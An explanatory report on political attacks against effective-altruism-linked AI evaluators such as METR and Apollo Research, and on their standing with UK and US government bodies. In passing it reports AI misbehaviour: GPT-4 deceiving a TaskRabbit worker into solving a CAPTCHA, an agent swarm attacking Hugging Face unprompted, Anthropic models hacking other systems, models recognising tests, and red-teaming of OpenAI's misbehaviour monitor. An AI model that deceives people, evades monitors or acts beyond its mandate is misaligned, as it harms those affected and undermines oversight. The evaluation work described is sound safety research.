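# Political criticism of AI evaluators funded by effective altruists, and its effect on their standing with the UK and US governments

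## The evaluators, their funders and the government offices they deal with

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations outside the AI companies that test the companies' models or review their safety practices. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small American nonprofit funded by donations. Some of these come from funds close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company admit a standing team of outside inspectors, and he gave METR as his example. The Trump administration was already at odds with the AI safety movement, and that same week the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This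 obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. By 18 September critics had singled out individuals at METR for close ties both to the movement and to the companies they would be inspecting, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). METR answered that it takes no money from those companies. Critics had made similar charges against other AI safety groups since 2023, but it is unclear whether the charges have hurt the evaluators' standing with the US and UK governments.

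### What an evaluator does

An evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do a specified thing, or whether it tends to do it unasked. METR has mostly tested ability. It describes its past research as measuring what AI agents (systems that act on a computer by themselves) can accomplish, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, its staff have also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research, an evaluator founded in London, concentrates on whether models deceive or work against their developers.

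METR's early work on "autonomous replication" illustrates the method. The evaluators started from an outcome they feared, an AI system spreading without human control, and broke it down into the abilities it would require: surviving on a cloud server, obtaining money and computing power, and using them to copy itself. OpenAI and Anthropic then gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude, their leading models of early 2023. The charity platform Giving What We Can reports that neither model could manage even fairly basic steps towards replicating itself. It also reports that GPT-4 persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) by pretending to be a person with impaired vision.

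Government officials can learn from this, without relying on the company's word, that the feared event was beyond the models of that day but that one ingredient of it, deceiving a person into helping, was already present. Both findings go out of date quickly, because the next model may succeed where this one failed. A negative result is also only as reliable as the evaluators' effort to draw the ability out. METR has been frank about the limits of those first tests, calling them informal pilots and saying that nobody should describe GPT-4 or Claude as audited. Its staff had worked under nondisclosure agreements, without the access a proper evaluation needs and with no right to tell outsiders what they found.

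Evaluators have since taken on other kinds of work, such as reviewing the arguments that companies make for the safety of their own systems. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That leaves open whether the risk is in fact low. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. Evaluators also investigate accidents. METR examined the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Evaluators test companies' defences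 too. According to METR, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving models and found several new weaknesses in it.

An evaluation's value to outsiders depends on the evaluator's terms of access. In October 2026 three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and redact any part of it. They said that Anthropic made no redactions, that they changed none of their conclusions, and that they worked only from the company's internal report.

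Amodei's proposal was meant to get past such arrangements. An embedded evaluator would have ongoing access like an employee's, check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, and report incidents. He compared the role to that of the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical reason for embedding evaluators. Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before its public release, whereas the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and many depend as much on the monitoring around the model as on the model itself. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour hard to interpret.

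Practice has so far fallen short of the proposal. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months, and METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged their access to be nothing like an employee's, noting that the engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

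### METR and Apollo Research

METR began as ARC Evals, the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It became a separate nonprofit in 2023 and took its present name. The group tests models and also drew up an early version of a now common company policy, under which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models reach measured levels of ability. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs pooled funds, recommended a grant to the group in 2023, reasoning that evaluators could test models for extremely dangerous abilities and that somebody could then demand strong guarantees from the developer.

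METR still relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. AI companies do give it free access to their models, which is worth a significant amount. METR says it discloses in its assessments any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

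On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business that may make profits but whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. It had started in May 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy and others, according to Luthien, an organisation that has been making the same change of legal form. At first Apollo was a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity with roots in effective altruism, rather than a charity in its own right. Rethink Priorities took in donations and passed them on, and Apollo told would-be donors that it relied mainly on philanthropy. Apollo said it was changing its legal form because the market for its research and evaluations was growing fast, and it set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. It reserved two board seats for independent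 directors who are to guard the mission, and it paid the old nonprofit a price for its intellectual property that an outside valuer had set.

METR and Apollo no longer face quite the same suspicion. Worries about what donors want apply to METR's present income, but mainly to Apollo's origins. Apollo now also faces pressure from customers and investors.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

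Effective altruism, the movement behind much of this money, began with charity rather than AI. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, traces the movement's intellectual roots to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Most people agree that they should ruin their clothes to save a drowning child. Singer argued that they should also give up comforts to save lives in foreign countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two financial professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to measure how much good charities achieve. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

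The way effective altruists choose causes led them from malaria nets to AI. They look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*). By that standard, slightly reducing the chance of a very large disaster can outrank a certain but modest benefit. If research lowered the probability of human extinction by one thousandth of a percentage point, it would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Many effective altruists also count future generations, a view called longtermism, which makes the figure enormous. The movement overlaps with the online "rationalist" community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

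This calculation depends entirely on the probability, which nobody can measure the way GiveWell measures deaths from malaria. Giving What We Can cites an opinion survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad outcome" from AI at 5%. President Trump has called the whole danger a hoax. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist carried by the Hindustan Times, is more sympathetic. It credits effective altruists with foreseeing the speed of AI progress and grants that they have a point about the risks, but objects that treating ethics as an optimisation problem plays down duties such as keeping promises or looking after one's family.

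Open Philanthropy applied these ideas to grantmaking on a large scale. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Karnofsky went on to lead it. Preventing an AI catastrophe suited its method because the possible harm was vast and governments and other foundations provided little money for the work. In 2017 it made a grant to OpenAI, reportedly of $30 million, and it became one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

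Coefficient Giving funded Apollo from early on. METR does not list it among the supporters named on its website, though METR says there are many others. The named supporters include long-established foundations, such as Pew and Packard, and funds with roots in effective altruism, such as Longview's.

The label "effective altruist" is hard to apply precisely. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, as the head of Giving What We Can told AFP in the Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), and some people whom critics place at its centre, including Amodei, keep their distance from it. An evaluator might have taken a grant from an effective altruist fund, employ people who hold the movement's views, or only share friends and former colleagues with it. A grant is evidence that the donor thought the work worth paying for, but separate evidence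 is needed to show what the staff believe and whether their beliefs affect their findings.

### The government institutes, and what standing consists of

Two government bodies matter most to the evaluators. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025; both are abbreviated as UK AISI. The US government also announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In June 2025 it refocused the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies run their own tests, so they can be an outside evaluator's customers, partners or competitors.

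An evaluator's standing with a government takes several forms, and it can lose one while keeping the others. The most obvious form is money from a contract or grant. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks, and the UK institute is one of its funders. Contracts leave records and have end dates, so a loss is fairly easy to see, but a contract running out does not show that anyone meant to punish the holder.

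A partnership is an agreement to work together, with or without payment. METR says that it is partnering with the UK institute and belongs to the consortium of outside organisations that NIST assembled around the American one. Partnerships are harder to track because one can lapse in practice while both sides still list it. METR still calls the American body the "AI Safety Institute Consortium", a name from before the 2025 change, and membership under that name is weak evidence of how much the two sides now work together.

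Advisory roles let evaluators put their views to officials. METR, for instance, sits on California's Cybersecurity Task Force. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September 2026, less than two weeks after Curi reported the attacks on METR's staff. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also testified to the Senate. Invitations from senators are evidence of the evaluators' standing in Congress, but the White House may view them quite differently.

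Some people from the evaluators take government jobs and bring their ideas with them. The best-known case is Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Appointees can stay on after a change of policy or leave for private reasons, so a departure alone does not show a loss of standing.

The last form is recognition in official policy, where a government may endorse outside evaluation without endorsing any particular evaluator. On 29 September 2026, two weeks after the Defense Department's post, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in which the companies agreed to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treated the accord as advocating steps similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators. OpenAI later presented its November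 agreements with METR, Apollo and the other two assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. METR thus gained work under a policy of the same administration that had been denouncing effective altruism, but OpenAI chose it, not a government official.

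## The critics of 2023 and 2024: a billionaire-funded network in government

Critics first targeted the people Open Philanthropy was paying to work on AI policy in Washington, and later the evaluators. On 13 October 2023 Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon, its technology lobbying reporter, headlined "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". A month earlier Politico had run a similar article about the advisers around Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Bordelon wrote mainly about fellows (specialists on temporary placements in Congress and federal agencies) and later about the think tanks around them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas cited several of his articles in 2024 when demanding documents from federal agencies and the research organisation RAND.

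### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people with AI expertise in government offices and think tanks. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In 2023 it received another $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

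Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised Bordelon's findings in Fortune. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his three chief lieutenants on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, which were both helping to write AI rules.

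The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits, universities and some other organisations lend staff to the government and keep paying them. Agencies gain expertise at no cost. They need not report the loans to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, so outsiders cannot easily find out how many such people work in the agencies. Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert. That description fits the government's record-keeping better than Horizon's conduct, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website, where Cruz's staff later looked them up.

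People had objected to privately paid officials before the dispute over effective altruism. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this objection after Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Schmidt Futures was the philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had large investments in AI companies. The critics of 2023 could therefore cite a general principle that people with a stake in a policy should not pay the officials who write it.

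### Why the critics minded

More than a dozen fellows is a small number among Washington's thousands of policy staff, so the critics' case depends on how few people in Congress understood the technology. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* says Congress has so little technical knowledge that briefings paid for by AI companies fill the gap. In an office without that knowledge, a single fellow can determine how the senator understands the subject. If the fellow then asks a think tank for a second opinion, and the same donor funds the think tank, the senator hears one school of thought from two apparently independent sources. Even fellows acting in good faith could leave their senators with a narrower view than they would otherwise have had.

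Critics feared that this narrower view put speculative catastrophe ahead of existing harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance. Bordelon quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. He mocked the idea that only the long-term risk mattered because AI would take over the world as in the *Terminator* films, and he asked what the claims rested on, how likely they were and how certain anyone could be. The choice of focus also matters commercially, because rules against discriminatory hiring software or intrusive surveillance restrict products that companies sell today, whereas a rule against a future superintelligence would affect them little until one is close. Lazzaro quoted Politico's summary of the fear that a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would "tie the hands of tech firms".

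The third complaint was about licensing. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Congress in 2023 that safety requirements could include a government-run licensing or registration system. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament then at Stanford, advised Congress to ask what any such suggestion would mean for the company's profits. A licence costs roughly the same for a company worth ten million dollars as for one worth a hundred billion, so it burdens small companies most. In Bordelon's article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised licensing, and Venkatasubramanian argued that limits on who may do "risky" AI work would give today's leading companies a head start. Open Philanthropy had ties to those companies, including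 its 2017 grant to OpenAI, and the critics thought it was no coincidence that groups it funded favoured rules the companies could accept.

### The replies

Mike Levine, responding for Open Philanthropy to criticism about licensing, wrote that rules aimed at the most advanced models would put special costs on companies that already had vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because the rules would not apply to the less dangerous systems they build.

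Levine and his critics were thinking of different small companies. Levine was right about start-ups that build modest products on modest models, since they would stay below any sensible threshold. His critics were right about start-ups that want to compete with OpenAI, which would have to build a model as powerful as OpenAI's and so cross the threshold with far less money for compliance. A licensing rule of this kind would therefore spare most small firms while protecting the leaders from the few that might replace them. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the largest models are, the issue behind Venkatasubramanian's questions.

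Effective altruists disagreed about the article online. Some thought Bordelon had held the critics to a much lower standard than the movement. They pointed out that effective altruists had written at great length about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, and that a few minutes' searching would have found this work. Others found the conflict-of-interest charge fair. One mentioned the investments, board seats and a marriage that connected Open Philanthropy's people with AI companies, and thought an outsider who trusted Open Philanthropy less could make the charge in good faith. The same commenter guessed that other industries' foundations would look no better under similar scrutiny. Another agreed with Venkatasubramanian in part, saying that the case for AI risk rests more on argument than data and that the movement, despite its emphasis on measurement, barely evaluates what its AI safety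 grants achieve.

Another reply was that the technology industry spent far more on lobbying than AI safety groups did. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 hirings of lobbyists for AI issues in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. (The 2023 figure represents 2,136 individuals, because a lobbyist with two clients counts twice.) When Bordelon reported in February 2024 on lobbying by AI safety groups, the blog Technoskeptic replied in *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* that the industry was outspending such groups by at least 200 to one.

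These figures count against the headline's claim that the network "took over" Washington, but they are weaker evidence against the worry about fellows, who already work inside the offices that lobbyists have to ask to meet. The legislative record is better evidence. Congress passed no major law regulating AI in this period, so if the fellows were trying to steer the Senate towards licences for advanced AI, they failed. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that both lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's own campaign for the inaction.

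Lazzaro's summary documents who paid the fellows and where they worked. It contains no example of a bill, amendment or memo that a fellow changed, and no evidence that Open Philanthropy told any fellow what to advise. The one fellow who came from OpenAI is the hardest to defend, because a former employer's interests are easier to identify than a philanthropist's. But even in that case, there is evidence only of a conflict of interest, not that the fellow acted on it.

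In *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon announced another programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, to place technical and policy specialists in federal offices quickly. The post uses the Trump administration's abbreviation for a presidential memorandum, so Horizon was evidently still seeking placements under a president whose officials disliked the movement that had funded its start.

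### Think tanks and the Biden order

A week after Politico's investigation, Matsakis (2023) reported in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, had appeared in the capital within months. Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models, and one of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

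The links Matsakis found were financial or personal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its funds through Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the previous year to study AI governance. Eric Gastfriend, co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had helped to start an effective altruist student group at Harvard, but he told Matsakis that he was funding the new organisation entirely himself. Daniel Colson of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had once co-directed a project to start such groups at every college. He had since tried to distance himself from the movement, and his first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance. Matsakis judged that the groups shared one broad ideological tradition despite their differences, and that lawmakers should hear from people outside it. Matsakis found no effective altruist money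 behind Gastfriend's or Colson's group, so in their cases that judgement is based on what they used to do and what they now argue for.

Politico's December 2023 report on RAND came closest to showing influence on a government text. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Section 4 told NIST to develop safety standards and required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government, including on the results of safety tests. Cruz summarized both Politico's findings and RAND's account in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. Shortly before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped with it. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for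 some provisions.

The two accounts differ on how much RAND wrote, but both say that an organisation with large Open Philanthropy grants advised on the order. Cruz put the grants at $16 million in 2023. He also said the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September. This overlap suggests that RAND may have influenced the order, but the White House was already preparing it when the official testified, so the overlap does not show where the ideas came from. Nor did Cruz produce evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for any provision. Think tanks often advise governments, and the strongest objection to RAND's role is the lack of disclosure, since readers of the order could not know who had drafted which parts or who was paying the drafters. The same month, members of Congress warned NIST about an AI grant to RAND.

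On 30 December Bordelon wrote more broadly about a culture clash in Washington between the newcomers and the city's established technology policy experts. He described "a small army" of effective altruists descending on the capital, and an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the movement's funders "an epic infiltration". The phrase spread more widely than the documents did, and VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* took it up in a report on the movement's ties to RAND and Anthropic. "Infiltration" implies concealment and a common plan, but a dozen people who share a philosophy and apply for similar jobs could look the same from outside.

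Critics also disagreed about what AI safety policy meant for the rivalry with China. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argued that the Biden White House had given effective altruist think tanks ready access, which they used to push a hawkish line that cast AI as a new arms race. Cruz, by contrast, warned in November 2024 that the Biden administration would put America behind China by tying its AI policies to the agendas of foreign countries.

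### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies about staff whose salaries came from outside the government. In his letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he noted that the White House said agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of Biden's order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. He suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest, and he asked for their names, offices, duties and written agreements. The request was reasonable whatever one thought of effective altruism, because no central record of such staff existed.

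Cruz's conclusion went further than his evidence. He named two donors, Schmidt and Moskovitz, called Moskovitz a leader of the effective altruism movement, and inferred that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. The title of the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, made the same claim. Schmidt had once run Google and Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook, but their philanthropy was not company spending. To support his claim, Cruz would have needed to show that the donors' money served the companies' interests, which Open Philanthropy disputed, at least on licensing. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a later and generally critical article, was more careful, noting that officials' ties to a think tank did not mean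 that the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions.

The September letter to RAND contained more basic errors. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but VentureBeat reported that Matheny had left it by the end of 2023. Matheny had been a trustee while RAND was advising on the Biden order, and that fact would have supported Cruz's argument nearly as well.

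In November Cruz turned to a British group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published. The letter was dated 21 November, and Cruz made it public on 2 December, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on ‘onerous’ AI* (2024). It concerned the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government, to register with the Justice Department. Cruz listed the Centre's political work: it had commented on federal policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington, and that week it was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He also showed that the Centre was a foreign body, with its leadership in Britain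 and little more than a virtual office in New York.

The law also requires that the group act at the order, request or direction of a foreign principal, or on its money. As evidence of this, Cruz cited the joint conference and research collaborations with the British institute. These show that the two worked together, but not that the British government gave the Centre instructions or paid for its lobbying. Without such a link, foreign staff and an address abroad do not make an organisation a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, presented the letter as a request for an investigation, but the letter asked only for documents for Cruz's own inquiry, including any record that the Centre had registered.

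Cruz's description of the Centre shows how much the criticism had changed in a year. The critics in Politico had complained that the philanthropists' network ignored present-day social harms, whereas Cruz accused the Centre of left-wing social policy because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He also objected to the Biden administration's work on disinformation and algorithmic discrimination, which is some evidence that concern about catastrophe had not crowded out these issues in the executive branch, whatever happened in the Senate. His November letter mentions neither effective altruism nor Open Philanthropy. Like Bordelon's sources, he complained that unelected outsiders were writing American policy, but he blamed European governments, which he portrayed as intent on regulation and censorship.

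### How near the criticism came to the evaluators

Lazzaro's summary of the October investigation, Matsakis's survey of think tanks, and Cruz's letters to the Commerce Secretary, RAND and the Attorney General do not mention Apollo Research or METR, including under METR's earlier name, ARC Evals. When Politico published, Apollo was five months old and ARC Evals was just separating from the Alignment Research Center. The reporting was about the placement of staff in Senate offices, which neither group was doing.

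Some of the criticism nevertheless involved people and organisations connected to the evaluators. Cruz's July letter gave Paul Christiano, by then at the US AI Safety Institute, as an example of an official tied to the dominant companies, because he had once led a team at OpenAI. Cruz did not mention that Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, although that fact would have been more useful to a critic of the evaluators. Rethink Priorities, which Matsakis described as a channel for Open Philanthropy's money, was also Apollo's sponsor at the time.

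Cruz's November letter came closest, because he was objecting to evaluation itself. He called the UK AI Safety Institute Britain's "AI regulator", although he quoted the British government's description of its task as building the means to understand AI's risks. He presented a conference on safety evaluations and risk thresholds as an attempt to regulate American companies from abroad. He also criticized the Centre for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. METR was a member too, so the same criticism would apply to it, though Cruz did not draw the connection.

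## The critics of 2025 and 2026: an ideological lobby that benefits Anthropic

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, revoked President Biden's executive order on AI within days, and made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI. Opponents of AI regulation now worked in the White House. The critics of 2023 had accused Open Philanthropy's network of helping the largest AI companies, but Sacks and his allies said that fear of AI was slowing American companies down, and that Anthropic was spreading the fear because the resulting rules would benefit the company. In 2025 they targeted Anthropic and, as before, RAND. They added METR in September 2026, when Amodei named it as the kind of inspector he wanted inside every leading AI company.

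### Jason Matheny's speech

The critics of 2023 had called the arrival of effective altruists in Washington an infiltration without showing that anyone had planned it. In September 2025 Fox News came closer to showing a plan when it reported that Jason Matheny, later the president of RAND, had told an effective altruism forum in 2017 that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" which effective altruists should be picking. Drawing on his work at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, he said that even fairly junior officials could have great influence, as could contractors and think tank experts outside government.

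A former Defense Department official said that Matheny had since placed people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and among its contractors. Fox News named neither the official nor any of these people. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny considers a wide range of views essential to good policy and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson denied that RAND approaches AI through the lens of existential threat, and said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting Biden's order and that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it.

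In the speech, Matheny openly said that he wanted the movement to influence policy from the inside. But urging like-minded people to apply for government jobs is ordinary politics, and Fox News had poor evidence that Biden's order served the movement. The network quoted the order's statement that realising AI's benefits requires mitigating its risks, which few people would dispute. It also quoted a passage about fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, harms that the critics of 2023 had accused effective altruists of neglecting.

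### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

On 14 October 2025, in response to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

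The quarrel over state laws had begun earlier that year, when the administration tried to use its main budget bill to stop states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. The blogger thezvi, a critic of Sacks, complained at the time in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* that Sacks constantly denounced an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". Anthropic then backed SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols.

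Sacks had a reasonable point about the states. A start-up with few lawyers may have to follow many different state laws if it sells across the country, and Anthropic helped keep the states free to pass them by opposing the ban. But SB 53, the law Anthropic backed, is a poor example of this burden, because its publication rule applies only to large companies. Clark defended rules of this kind in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, saying that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. He compared them to food and medicine labels. Unlike the 2023 licensing idea, a revenue threshold would exempt a start-up with a very powerful model until it was earning hundreds of millions of dollars.

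Sacks's claim about Anthropic's motive is harder to assess, because supporting SB 53 made sense both for a company that feared its own technology and for one that wanted to look responsible without giving up much.

A week later the argument became openly partisan. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and prominent Democratic donor, defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and that Anthropic's real agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. A duty to publish safety protocols has no obvious connection to a chatbot's political slant, so the second accusation looks more like an insult than a serious argument.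 Amodei rejected the charges in a statement stressing his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. Clark had already called Sacks's attack "perplexing", since Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

Anthropic's later conduct fits Sacks's account badly. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised the company over a leaked draft bill it had shared with Congress. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin objected that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems. A company trying to regulate its rivals through the states would be unlikely to propose overriding state law. But Calvin, a safety advocate, was making his own accusation of regulatory capture, that Anthropic wanted federal rules lenient enough to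 suit itself.

By August 2026 Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and he accused it and OpenAI of gambling with human lives. Sacks pointed out on the *All-In* podcast that the Wall Street Journal had published its story on the resignation about 18 minutes before Coxon's post. He also asked what Coxon had revealed, since Coxon had told WIRED that Anthropic was not yet cutting corners.

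Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter sympathetic to Sacks, added an argument about money. Calvin of Encode AI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had been among the first to share Coxon's post. Both organisations had grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. The timing is good evidence that somebody briefed the newspaper in advance, as is common with planned announcements, but not that Tallinn was involved. The newsletter conceded that no document shows him directing a post, and Coxon was attacking a company in which Tallinn had invested.

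Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei therefore proposed three steps for slowing the improvement of AI models:

- Every leading AI company would admit embedded evaluators.
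- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

The rest of the plan depended on the evaluators, because a company is unlikely to slow down unless it can check that its competitors are slowing down too. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other leading companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk endorsed the call for a slower pace, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

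Amodei acknowledged that his advocacy had brought accusations of "doomerism" and regulatory capture before, and this proposal left him open to them again. He headed a leading company and was asking governments to impose its preferred form of inspection on its competitors. His example of an inspector was METR, a group Anthropic already worked with. Anthropic had just announced an eight-week partnership with METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

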